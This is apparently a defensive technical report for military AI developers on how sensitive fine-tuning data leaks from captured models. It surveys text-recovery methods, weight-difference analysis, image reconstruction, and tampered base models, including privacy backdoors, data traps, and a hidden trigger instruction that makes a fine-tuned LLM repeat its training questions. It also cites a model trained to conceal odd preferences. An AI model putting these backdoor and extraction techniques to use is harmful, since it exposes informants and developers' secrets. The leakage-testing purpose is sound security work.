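The researchers repeated the test with the base model removed (β = 0) and with different cut-offs. The table gives the mean score over the five topics for two of the four models. The standard cut-off, described above, is 0.10, and with a cut-off of 0 the method considered every token.

| Cut-off | Gemma-3-1B, no base | Gemma-3-1B, with base (β = 1) | Qwen3-32B, no base | Qwen3-32B, with base (β = 1) |
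|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.60 | 3.13 | 3.96 |
| 0.05 | 3.11 | 4.29 | 2.38 | 3.49 |
| 0.10 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 1.82 | 3.49 |
| 0.50 | 3.44 | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.00 |

At the standard cut-off, removing the base model lowered the score from 4.31 to 3.71 for the small model and from 3.49 to 1.82 for the large one. The cut-off caused much of the large model's drop. With no cut-off, the large model scored 3.13 without the base model. Brzozowski and colleagues explain that a large model spreads its probability over many possible words, so a strict cut-off can remove the words that fine-tuning added.

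A fairer comparison uses the best cut-off for each method. With those cut-offs, using the base model added 0.60 points for the small model and 0.83 for the large one, and raising β to 2 added another 0.40 for the large one. The public base model clearly helps, but a captor without it could still have recovered some of these facts. A developer should therefore also sample from the fine-tuned model alone, and try more than one cut-off before concluding that nothing can be recovered.

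### The expert who did not exist

The recovered passages repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking researcher in one topic, the chair of a drug committee in another and a chemist studying Roman concrete in a third. Anthropic's Claude had written the training documents and reused the invented name. Nobody meant to teach the models her name, but they learned it along with the false facts.

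The researchers counted how often her name appeared in the training documents and in 200 recovered passages for each topic.

| Topic | Training documents that name her | Recovered passages that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| A vote in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

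In the first four topics, her share of the recovered passages was between 0.31 and 1.02 times her share of the documents. The figure for Roman concrete may be low because she competes with another invented scientist, whom the researchers included on purpose and who appears in 98.9% of those documents. Cake baking does not fit the pattern at all. The researchers suggest that a different version of the document generator may be responsible, but they could not confirm it.

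Real military records also contain names that are incidental to the subject of the record. The same officer may sign half the patrol reports, and every report may carry the unit's name and a radio call sign. Repetition makes these some of the easiest details to recover, but a developer looking for secrets in the text could overlook them.

EdgeRunner 20B learned from questions and answers that a language model had written. A pipeline like that could introduce invented people of its own, and a captor might waste time looking for them. The developer should not count on this, because a name that appears in contradictory roles is easy to spot. In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the summarising model concluded without being asked that the training data was synthetic or made up.

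### Templates from ordinary task data

The false-fact documents were designed to teach a model a few claims. Brzozowski and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on existing datasets of reasoning problems, which are closer to ordinary task training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass on each of four datasets and on a mixture of all four. They made two versions of each model, one of which was also trained on worked reasoning.

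Here, a description earned a high score if it identified the field, the type of task and the format of the questions and answers, so the scores do not measure how many individual records each method recovered. Contrastive decoding scored 5 on all four single datasets without worked reasoning, and between 3 and 5 on the versions with it. It also identified all four datasets in the mixture and reproduced their question templates. The activation method averaged no more than 2 on any of the ten models.

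The patrol report form is the laptop assistant's equivalent of a question template. These results suggest that a captor may be able to get the form's wording from the model without finding a blank copy.

### Diff Mining recovers lists of words

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for words that fine-tuning makes more likely even in unrelated text. Their method compares the two models' logits (raw token scores):

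Δᵥ(x) = logit of v under the fine-tuned model − logit of v under the base model

where x is the text so far. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 web passages. At each of these 30,000 positions, the method notes the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then ranks tokens by how often they made the list. It never asks the model to write anything, so it can pick up words whose probability rose but stayed too low for them to appear in normal output.

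The hardest test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained it to have 52 odd preferences, and then to hide them. One preference was for adding chocolate to recipes, even where it made no sense. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions in ordinary web text. The method recovered words related to about a third of the 52 preferences.

The choice of text affected which preferences showed up. Multilingual text brought out words related to a preference about colour words in Spanish answers, and maths problems brought out "odds", which matched a preference about how to write probabilities. A developer should therefore run the method on public military writing as well as general web text, since a captor could easily do the same.

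Kocher and colleagues also grouped words that rose together in the same contexts. For a model trained on both cake baking and code comments, baking and programming words formed separate groups. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capital letters from headings in the training documents. On a military model, such groups could separate the subjects of several secret projects. But a rare place name would probably appear only in fragments, because the vocabulary is unlikely to have a single token for it.

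### Diff interpretation tuning produces a summary

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to describe its own fine-tuning. Their method, diff interpretation tuning, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of the base model, each on a different known subject.
2. Train one additional LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes the copy answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
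3. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

In one experiment, each fine-tuned copy of a model had a hidden topic that it mentioned only when the user's message began with a secret three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the real topic. When the fine-tuned models were asked directly, without the adapter, their answers averaged 1.21.

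In another experiment, each copy learned from 100 news stories about the same event, and the adapter had to produce the headline the stories were based on, which was not in the training data. The average scores were 4.22 for the Qwen model and 4.56 for a Gemma model of similar size.

Each adapter worked only on the kind of task it had learned. The one trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on news stories with the Qwen model, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on hidden topics. A captor would therefore have to create thousands of fine-tuned models with invented military data that resembled the real training set. The headline test also had 100 stories about each event, while a patrol may be covered by only one or two reports.

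The method could not recover exact codes. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret three-digit code instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Convoy times and grid references in patrol reports may still be recoverable, because they are text that the model learned to write. The code was a condition for the model to recognise in its input, and the researchers suspect that working backwards to such a condition is especially hard.

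Full fine-tuning gives only partial protection. The topic adapter had learned from very small LoRA changes, but it still worked well on a fully fine-tuned Gemma model. It worked less well on a Qwen model, though still better than chance.

### Facts that appear once

The strongest results above come from training data unlike most military records. Each false-fact model was trained on about 40,000 synthetic documents of roughly 500 tokens, all about the same few claims. The laptop assistant's 12,000 patrol reports describe many different events, and an informant's name may appear in only one of them. Training makes five passes over all the reports, so the one containing the name is repeated no more often than the others.

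The counts for Dr. Rodriguez indicate roughly how much this matters. The table assumes that a name appears in recovered passages in proportion to its share of the training documents, with a ratio of either 1 or 0.31, the lowest the researchers found.

| Invented item in the patrol reports | Reports that contain it | Average passages per appearance, ratio 1 | Average passages per appearance, ratio 0.31 |
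|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who signs half the reports | 6,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Checkpoint Amber | 40 | 300 | about 970 |
| Informant named once | 1 | 12,000 | about 39,000 |

Fifty passages would almost certainly reveal the officer, but even at the higher ratio they would have only about a 15% chance of mentioning Checkpoint Amber. The developer would need about 900 passages to raise that chance to 95%. Finding no leaks with the published settings is therefore very weak evidence that rare facts can't be recovered.

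These figures are useful for deciding how large a test to run, but not for predicting leakage. The four topics that fit the pattern had her name in at least 24.6% of their documents, and the only topic with a lower share, cake baking, was far from fitting it. The researchers also did not test the effect of changing only how often the name appeared. For a name that appears once, the model may write a plausible invented name instead, which would make the real one rarer than the table suggests.

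Minder and colleagues varied the number of training documents directly. With fewer documents, the trace in the activations became weaker, but the models also learned the false facts less well. This fits the earlier evidence that repetition strengthens memorisation. The experiment does not show what happens to one unusual report in a large and varied collection, the case that matters most for the informant.

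### Mixing in unrelated text

The same researchers also mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web documents with the 40,000 false-fact documents in the fine-tuning data. Even one web document for every ten false-fact documents clearly weakened the trace in the activations. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2.

In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the trace fell to the level of an untrained comparison at the lowest mix, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost less of what they had learned. In one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, some words related to the topic remained visible at every mix.

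Traces of the fine-tuning data can remain even when activation differences reveal little. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on versions of Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking, mixed with different amounts of web text. It found more relevant words than the activation method at every mix, including two web documents for each false-fact document. The comparison covered one model and one topic, and its activation method was simpler than Patchscope, which usually gives better results. Even so, a developer who adds unrelated text should repeat the output-based tests before claiming that it reduced leakage.

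Mixing in unrelated text may also protect individual secrets less well than it hides the overall subject. The activation method depends on what the fine-tuning documents all have in common, and unrelated text makes the training set less uniform. An informant's name that appears in one report isn't part of what the documents share. Adding web text makes the name a smaller share of the training data, but the model still trains on the report just as many times.

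### Running the test on a military model

None of these methods applies directly to the drone classifier, because it does not write text and has no vocabulary for turning an activation difference into words. The methods do suit the laptop assistant, and its developer can improve on the published audits by searching the recovered text for known secrets instead of asking a language model for a score.

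Before the test, the developer should list the names, places, times and phrases that would cause harm if leaked, and count how many training reports contain each one. The list should include signatures, headers and other repeated details. After generating the passages, the developer can search them for every item and report the results by how often the items appeared in training. Otherwise, a high recovery rate for common place names could hide the leak of a single informant's name, or a low average could hide an officer's name that is recovered every time.

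Some matches will be coincidences, because a model trained on thousands of patrol reports can generate a checkpoint name that happens to be real. The developer can use the held-back reports to estimate how often this happens. Suppose the developer searches the passages for 500 names that appear only in the training reports and 500 similar names that appear only in the held-back ones. If the search finds 30 of the training names and 5 of the held-back names, about 25 of the 30 probably came from the training data.

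## Test what the weight difference reveals about documents and images

A captor can study the weight difference, the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, even when the model writes no text, as with the drone classifier. Researchers have used the weight difference in language models to find public documents that can stand in for the training data and to estimate how much of the data covered each subject. They have also recovered pictures resembling the training images from the weights of small image classifiers.

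### One record and one training step

A linear layer takes a list of numbers x and computes y = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of biases, one for each output. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each output increased. One training step on a single record changes the layer by

ΔW = −η g xᵀ and Δb = −η g

where η is the learning rate. The entry of g xᵀ in row i and column j is gᵢxⱼ, so every row is x multiplied by some number. A matrix like this has rank one. Dividing row i of ΔW by entry i of Δb cancels −ηgᵢ and leaves x. *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) gives this as the case in which an attacker can recover the input exactly, as long as at least one entry of g is not zero.

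The table shows the result for x = (2, 1, 3), g = (0.5, −1) and η = 0.1.

| | Change in the weights | Change in the bias | Weights divided by bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | −0.10, −0.05, −0.15 | −0.05 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Output 2 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.10 | 2, 1, 3 |

None of this works without the starting weights. If the first row of W was (0.73, −0.41, 0.18) before the step and (0.63, −0.46, 0.03) after it, the captor cannot work out the change from the second set of values alone. The captor can get the starting weights from the public base model, except for those of a final layer that the developer added for its own target classes. That layer's random starting values are not in any public file.

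### How batches, later layers and repeated steps blur the record

When a step uses a batch of records, their rank-one matrices add up. *SPEAR* (2024) proves that the sum has rank at most the number of records in the batch. *ARES* (2026) shows that dividing a row by its bias then gives a weighted average of the inputs. For example, if a second record has the input (0, 4, 1) and three times as large a gradient at that output, the division gives (0.5, 3.25, 1.5), which matches neither record. *SPEAR* describes how to separate the inputs in some small batches, using the zeros that a common type of layer leaves in the gradients.

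In a language model, every token counts as a separate input. *DAGER* (2024) applies the same limit to attention layers, where the rank of the gradient is at most the number of tokens in the batch. A 2,880 × 2,880 matrix cannot have a rank above 2,880, so even a batch of ten 300-token patrol reports, 3,000 tokens in total, is too large for the limit to reveal anything.

Later layers blur the record further, because each takes the previous layer's output as input and only the first layer receives the record itself. In a vision model, the first layer is usually a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, so its gradient mixes contributions from the whole image. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) explains that a fully connected layer has an exact solution because it does not share weights in this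 way.

Most of this research concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train one model by sending weight updates to a server. The server receives each update separately, but a captor has only their sum. If the laptop assistant's 12,000 reports average 300 tokens, five passes over them sum 18 million rank-one matrices in each layer, and g changes during training because it depends on the current weights. Many developers also use Adam, a training method that rescales the step for each weight. Its first step moves every weight by almost the same amount, which preserves the signs of the gradient's entries but not their sizes.

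The weight difference can still suggest which tokens appeared in the fine-tuning data. A language model begins with a table that has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and a training step changes only the rows for tokens in the batch. After full fine-tuning, a row identical to the base model's probably belongs to a token that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, changes the unused rows too, but all in the same proportion. Comparing the two tables is quick, and a changed row for a rare surname or a foreign script could be informative. The check fails if the model uses the same table to produce its output, if rounding hides the small changes, or if the table was frozen during fine-tuning, as it usually is with LoRA.

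### SELECT searches for public documents that would have the same effect

A captor can look for public documents that would have changed the base model's weights in the same direction as the fine-tuning did, instead of trying to separate the individual records. Morris and colleagues developed a method for this, called SELECT, in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They assume the attacker has the base and fine-tuned weights, can run both models, and knows the training method and the number of steps. The attacker has none of the fine-tuning data but has a large pool of other text.

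For each document x in the pool, the attacker calculates the training step that x would cause in the base model, then measures how far that step points along the weight difference:

s(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

Here ℓ is the loss, and θ₀ and θ_f are the weights of the base and fine-tuned models. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but it is necessary because training moves the weights against the gradient.

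Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (0.4, −0.2).

| | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training step | (0.3, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.3) |
| First weight | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04 |
| Second weight | −0.1 × −0.2 = 0.02 | 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.06 |
| Score | 0.14 | −0.10 |

Document 1 would have moved the model towards its fine-tuned state, and Document 2 would have moved it away.

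SELECT builds the set greedily, adding one document at a time so that the total step points along the difference. Taking the documents with the highest scores would give a poor set, because many of them are nearly the same. Suppose the attacker has chosen Document 1 and can add either a near-copy of it or a third document with a step of (0.1, −0.1). The near-copy scores 0.14 and the third document scores 0.06. But the steps for Document 1 and the third document add up to (0.4, −0.2), which equals the difference, while the steps for two copies of Document 1 add up to (0.6, −0.2). Anyone rebuilding the method would need to compare the direction of the running total with the difference, because the objective printed in the paper adds up the individual scores and would still favour the near-copy.

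A document's gradient can also change during training, and the captor has no saved copies from the middle. Morris and colleagues replace these with points on a straight line between the two models:

θ̂ⱼ = (1 − j/P) θ₀ + (j/P) θ_f

where P sets the number of points. (The printed version of this formula also has an error.) If the base weights are (1.0, 1.0) and the fine-tuned weights are (1.4, 0.8), the halfway point is (1.2, 0.9). SELECT computes each document's gradient at every point, compares it with the remaining distance to θ_f, and adds up the results.

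The researchers used only the gradient of the last layer and compressed it to 4,096 numbers to save computing time. This shortcut would fail on the laptop assistant if its LoRA file leaves the last layer unchanged, because the weight difference there would be zero. A tester would then have to use the layers that LoRA did change, and Morris and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Results with substitute data

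Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, on 10,000 records from each of three classification datasets. They used the fine-tuned model to label a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and chose 1,000 of these. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the chosen passages and measured its accuracy on the original task.

| Training data | AG News (4 classes) | DBPedia (14 classes) | IMDB (2 classes) |
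|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Passages with the highest individual scores | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Passages chosen by SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| The real fine-tuning data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data on AG News, about two-fifths on DBPedia and a third on IMDB. Some of the accuracy in every row comes from the fine-tuned model's labels, which the random passages also had.

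They also tested Llama-3.2 models fine-tuned to continue ordinary text, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Lower is better. For the model with 3 billion parameters, perplexity was 3.31 with random documents, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the real data. For the model with 1 billion, it was 4.15, 2.61 and 2.15. But choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63 on the smaller model, so the weight difference added almost nothing there. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of which collection supplied the training data and which supplied the pool.)

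The chosen documents were good substitutes for the training data, but they were hardly more similar to it than random ones. In the Llama tests, both had about 85% vocabulary overlap with the real data. On AG News, SELECT reduced a measure of distance in meaning from 1.11 to 1.07, while replacing the chosen passages with real records reduced it to 0.685 in a separate check. A captor who ran SELECT on the laptop assistant with a pool of public military writing could train a similar assistant on the result, but would not learn the informants' names, because they are not in the pool.

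The risk is greater when the pool contains real training records. Morris and colleagues varied the share of real records in the pool from 10% to about 90%, and the selected data came closer to the originals as that share rose. They suggest that an attacker might be able to locate real records this way. But random selection from the same pool would also improve, so the trend alone does not show how well SELECT identifies real records. An enemy could use a stolen email archive as the pool. The developer can simulate this by mixing training reports with reports held back from training and measuring how many of each SELECT chooses.

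Accuracy on AG News depended heavily on the choice of pool. It was 36.3% with film reviews, 79.2% with Wikipedia passages and 81.8% with AG News articles. A wrong guess about the training method mattered much less. Across nine combinations of methods for the original and the copy, SELECT's perplexity was between 1.97 and 2.73, while random selection never did better than 3.39.

### Estimating how much of the data covered each subject

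In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used a similar score to estimate the mix of subjects in the fine-tuning data. They took sample texts on each subject and calculated how far a training step on each text would move the model towards the fine-tuned weights, starting from 15 points between the base and fine-tuned weights. They then averaged the scores by subject and used a small neural network, trained on models with known mixtures, to convert the averages into each subject's share of the data.

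They tested this on BERT and GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on 5,000 records at a time. The average error in each subject's share was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares for all subjects. Suppose the patrol reports cover four sectors in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With an error of about 5 percentage points per sector, the estimate would probably still show where the unit patrols most, but an error of about 10 points could easily reverse the top two.

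The tester needs samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, already sorted by subject. For patrol reports, the tester would need captured reports from every sector, and the method cannot reveal a sector missing from those samples.

### Images from classifiers built on a frozen encoder

Developers often build an image classifier by freezing a public encoder and training a small network on its output. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the small network assigns to a class. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024), Oz, Yehudai and colleagues recovered recognisable training images from such classifiers. They used four public encoders, each producing 768 numbers per image. The small network had one hidden layer of 500 units and learned from 100 photographs of food or wildlife.

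The attack relies on a mathematical result about certain networks that sort inputs into two classes. With enough training, their weights approach (up to an overall scale)

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇φ(xᵢ; θ)

where φ is the network's output, xᵢ is a training embedding, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and λᵢ is zero or more. Only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes have a λ above zero, so these are the ones an attacker can recover. The attack has four steps:

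1. Start from 500 random embeddings and adjust them, along with their λ values, until the sum matches the captured weights.
2. Repeat this 50 to 100 times with different settings, which gives 25,000 to 50,000 candidates.
3. Group similar candidates and average those in each of the largest groups.
4. For each average, search for an image that the public encoder would turn into a similar embedding.

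The last step took about 30 minutes per image on an NVIDIA V100 processor, so the attacker needs to group the candidates for the attack to be practical. The researchers demonstrated grouping on one of the food classifiers, but for most of the published examples they chose candidates by comparing them with the real training data. Many of the recovered pictures clearly resembled particular training photographs, while others only showed the same sort of subject. The attack does not use the small network's starting weights. The public model helps by providing the encoder, which the attacker needs to turn embeddings back into pictures.

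The attack worked poorly when the trained part was a single linear layer, and images were harder to recover from convolutional encoders. It also works much less well on networks trained without weight decay. Oz and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning. They tried up to 2,000 training images, but counted matching embeddings instead of inspecting pictures. The attack recovered more when the network was large relative to the training set.

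The size of the training set matters because each training image adds 769 unknowns (the embedding and its λ), while the attacker gets only one equation per weight in the small network. The network has about 385,000 weights, so 100 images leave about five equations for every unknown. With the drone classifier's 6,000 frames, the same network would leave roughly one equation for every twelve unknowns.

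Even a perfect match to the weights does not prove that a recovered image is real. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) studied the same type of attack on two-layer networks. They proved that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many other training sets can fit the weights equally well. For example, a blend of two images can sometimes replace both without affecting the fit. In experiments, they also found that reconstructions got worse the less the attacker knew about the range of values in the data. This ambiguity would not fully protect a drone classifier, because a captor knows what aerial footage looks like and can rule out implausible reconstructions.

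Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes this attack less reliable, but Oz and colleagues found that the number of good reconstructions rose with training and then levelled off. The developer of the drone classifier therefore can't assume that thirty passes make the model either safer from this attack or more exposed to it.

### Training a network to read another network's weights

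Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, used a more general method. They trained 2.56 million small classifiers on known images, then trained another network to take a classifier's weights and produce one of its training images. The attacker must know the classifier's design, how the developer trained it, and the number and kind of training images, but does not need any of the actual training images or the exact starting weights of the new layers.

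The researchers attacked classifiers in which only the new final layers had changed. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it was close enough to a real training image, and as a false positive if it was equally close to an image in an unrelated training set of the same size. The table gives the share of successful attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Images | 10 training images | 40 training images |
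|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| Small colour photographs | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| Faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

Unlike the method from Oz and colleagues, this attack worked on convolutional encoders with a single trained layer. It also worked, though less well, when the attacker practised on a different collection of photographs. Success fell sharply with 40 images because the network could often come close by producing a typical picture of the right class.

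The new layers started from very small random weights, which is probably why the attacker didn't need to know their exact values. Larger starting weights weakened the attack, but weights large enough to stop it also greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy.

Maciazek and Allison expect their attack to be reliable only for classes with very few images. In the face experiment, the person whose image they reconstructed appeared in one of every ten training images. By analogy, if the drone classifier's training set contained only three frames of a newly observed vehicle, those frames would be the most at risk of reconstruction. However, Maciazek and Allison did not test a rare class within a training set of thousands.

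### An attacker who has every image but one

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) give the attacker all the training images except one, along with the training method and usually the starting weights. The attacker trains thousands of models, each on the known images plus a different extra image. The attacker then uses these models to train another network to reconstruct the extra image from a model's weights, and applies that network to the captured model.

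The table shows the average squared error per pixel. For comparison, the first row gives the error for the closest image the attacker already had.

| | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image already available | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstruction with known starting weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Reconstruction with unknown starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

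Without the starting weights, the reconstruction was worse than choosing the closest known image. For the digits, training 5 million models from varied starting weights did not help. Balle and colleagues point out that an attacker knows the starting weights when a developer has fine-tuned a public model.

Knowing the starting weights also allowed the attacker to recover a photograph from a model trained on 50,000 others, with an error of 0.0039. A large training set therefore does not necessarily erase the effect of one image. But the classifiers were tiny, with about 55,000 parameters for the photographs, and were right only 40% to 50% of the time. Each training step also used the whole dataset by default, and reconstruction became harder with random batches in an unknown order, especially at high learning rates. The network that took the photograph classifiers' weights as input had 226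 million parameters, so the same approach would need a very large amount of compute against a detector with tens of millions of weights.

For simpler models, the attacker can calculate the missing record directly. Suppose a developer freezes an encoder and trains one final layer to tell vehicles from background. If training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, with no weight decay, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the missing record's gradient is the negative of the sum of the others. If the known records' gradients add up to (−0.4, −0.2, −0.6) for the weights and −0.2 for the bias, the missing one contributes (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) and 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives an embedding of (2, 1, 3), as in the single-step example. Balle and colleagues prove that this works for logistic regression, which is equivalent to this final layer, whether or not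 the model is overfitted. The attacker does not need the starting weights.

A real captor would rarely know this much. The closest case might be an enemy who stole a supplier's training set just before the supplier added a final image. The developer can still use this attack as a worst-case test, because if it fails to recover an image, the same method is unlikely to succeed with less information.

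### Detectors fine-tuned on thousands of images

A brief search found no published reconstruction of training images from an object detector fine-tuned from public weights, or from any fully fine-tuned vision model with a training set of thousands. The image studies above all concern classifiers. Unless the attacker already had nearly all the training images, researchers recovered actual pictures only from small training sets. The largest had 100 images for classifiers built on a pretrained encoder, and 500 for a classifier without an encoder, which Oz and colleagues used to test their grouping method. This does not show that the drone classifier is safe, because full fine-tuning changes far more weights, and the captor knows the starting values of all except those in the new final layer.

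More recent work still gives the attacker more access than a captor would have. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from LoRA updates to a public vision model in federated learning. In the main tests, the attacker saw the update from one step on one image. Even then, several images could produce nearly the same update, and some reconstructions had patches in the wrong places. The results improved greatly when the server added trainable layers that recorded each patch's position. A captor sees only the sum of many updates and cannot influence the model's design.

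Membership inference probably still works on training sets too large for reconstruction. Bai and colleagues found that when only the final layer was retrained, LiRA detected a median of 97% of members at a 1% false-positive rate with 8 training images per class, and 71% with 16. In Maciazek and Allison's digit and photograph experiments, the reconstruction rate had already fallen to about 5% with 4 images per class. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a failed reconstruction does not rule out a successful membership test.

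For a classifier with a frozen encoder, a reconstruction test takes fairly little compute because the developer can calculate every embedding once and train only the small final layers thousands of times. The test should start with the classes that have the fewest images. If the recovered pictures resemble frames from the held-back flights as often as frames from the training flights, the attack is probably reproducing only the general appearance of such footage.

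For a fully fine-tuned classifier or detector, the developer can try SELECT's score as a membership test. The developer would calculate each frame's training step at weights halfway between the public and fine-tuned models, then measure how far the step points along the weight difference in the layers both models share. The final layer would keep its fine-tuned weights, because the public model has no output for the military target classes. The search found no published detection rates for this use, so the developer should compare the result with LiRA's.

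## Choose the base model and the fine-tuning method to reduce leakage

Developers can reduce leakage through their choice of base model, fine-tuning method and data preparation. Most of the measurements below come from language models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, so developers of larger models should repeat the leakage tests after each change.

### Check that the base model is genuine

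Anyone can upload a model to a sharing site, so an enemy could publish an altered copy of a popular base model and wait for a military supplier to use it. *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways the wrong file can reach a developer. The developer may mistype the model's name, a software tool may automatically install a fake package with a higher version number, or an attacker may break into the site and replace the file.

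The developer can catch all of these by computing the hash of each downloaded file, the short fingerprint described earlier, and comparing it with the one from the publisher. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) recommends that publishers release these hashes and that users insist on them. The developer should get the publisher's hash from a different place than the file, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it.

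The check takes minutes and doesn't affect the model's performance. But a matching hash only proves that the file is the one the publisher released. It gives no protection if the publisher or someone else altered the model before its release.

### How a tampered base model increases leakage

In Wen and colleagues' attack, the attacker has a list of records and wants to know which of them a victim will use for fine-tuning. The attacker trains a public language model to memorise the whole list, then publishes the modified model. When the victim fine-tunes it, the training reinforces the model's memory of the listed records that the victim uses, while the model tends to forget the others. This widens the difference in loss that a membership test relies on.

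Wen and colleagues tested this attack on a model with 125 million parameters, with made-up personal details as the target records. With full fine-tuning, tampering raised detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 4.9% to 87.4%. With LoRA, it rose from 2.0% to 32.6%. The tampered model predicted ordinary text as well as the original. The attack also worked on CLIP, a public image model. On a standard photo dataset, detection rose from 18.8% to 50.3%, and the fine-tuned model lost only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

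The attacker has to choose the target records in advance, and an enemy could choose its own supply plans. Detection also rose to about 66% for similar records that the attacker had not chosen.

A tampered base model can also let an attacker reconstruct training records. One training step on one record can leave a copy of that record in a layer's weights, but later steps normally blur it. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a second paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, prevented this blurring with "data traps", small parts of the network that each respond to very few inputs. When a training record activates a trap, the training step writes the record into the trap's weights and switches the trap off. Later steps then leave the copy unchanged, and anyone who captures the weights can read it.

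Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples this way, including recognisable photographs from an image model and nearly perfect copies of sentences from a text classifier. The traps lowered accuracy, and a trap that failed to switch off could ruin the training. The method applies to classifiers trained with full fine-tuning, such as the drone classifier. Feng and Tramèr did not test it with LoRA.

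The third kind of tampering needs no access to the weights after fine-tuning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained a base model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user questions from its training data. After a victim fine-tuned the model, the same instruction made it repeat the victim's questions. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew the first word of every question. Training for more passes could make the leak worse.

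This attack depends on the victim training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which some popular software does by default. A developer with question-and-answer data, like that of EdgeRunner 20B, can compute the loss on the answers alone. This should prevent the attack, although other tests could still target the answers. It would not help the laptop assistant, because that model learns from whole patrol reports.

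Testing the base model before fine-tuning is unlikely to reveal the tampering. Liu and colleagues ran a membership test on clean and tampered bases using records that neither had seen, and the AUC was close to 0.5 for both. Zhang and colleagues could detect their hidden instruction by trying similar wording, but not when they replaced it with a meaningless string. A developer who doubts a publisher can fine-tune a second base from an unrelated publisher on the same records and compare the leakage. Much higher leakage from one base would be a warning, but similar leakage would not rule out a hidden instruction.

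### A secret intermediate base

A developer can also make the public base less useful to a captor by adding a stage of training. The developer first trains the public base on harmless military text, such as published doctrine, and keeps the resulting model secret. The sensitive data comes in a second stage. If θ₀ stands for the public weights, θₘ for the secret intermediate weights and θ_f for the final weights, the captor can compute only

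θ_f − θ₀ = (θₘ − θ₀) + (θ_f − θₘ)

The last term contains the effect of the sensitive data, and the captor cannot separate it exactly without θₘ or other information about the two stages. This is the argument for secrecy, but the published tests cover only parts of that argument.

Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who had the intermediate model. They trained GPT-2 on text similar to the victim's data to produce this model. The victim then fine-tuned small added networks on top of it, and the attacker used it as the reference. On the Enron emails, the AUC was 0.929, compared with 0.812 when the victim started from ordinary GPT-2 and the attacker trained a reference on the same similar text. For an attacker with no reference, the extra training stage raised the AUC only from 0.550 to 0.553, although the stage was shorter in that test.

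A captor of a military model would be between these two cases, holding the public base but not the intermediate model. None of these experiments measured that case, but the nearest evidence suggests that keeping the intermediate model secret would give limited protection. In the earlier comparison of references by Ilić and colleagues, EZ-MIA lost little accuracy when its reference had some unrelated extra training. A captor would face the reverse mismatch, with the extra training in the target and not in the reference. A captor could also train the public base on published doctrine to make a rough copy of the intermediate model.

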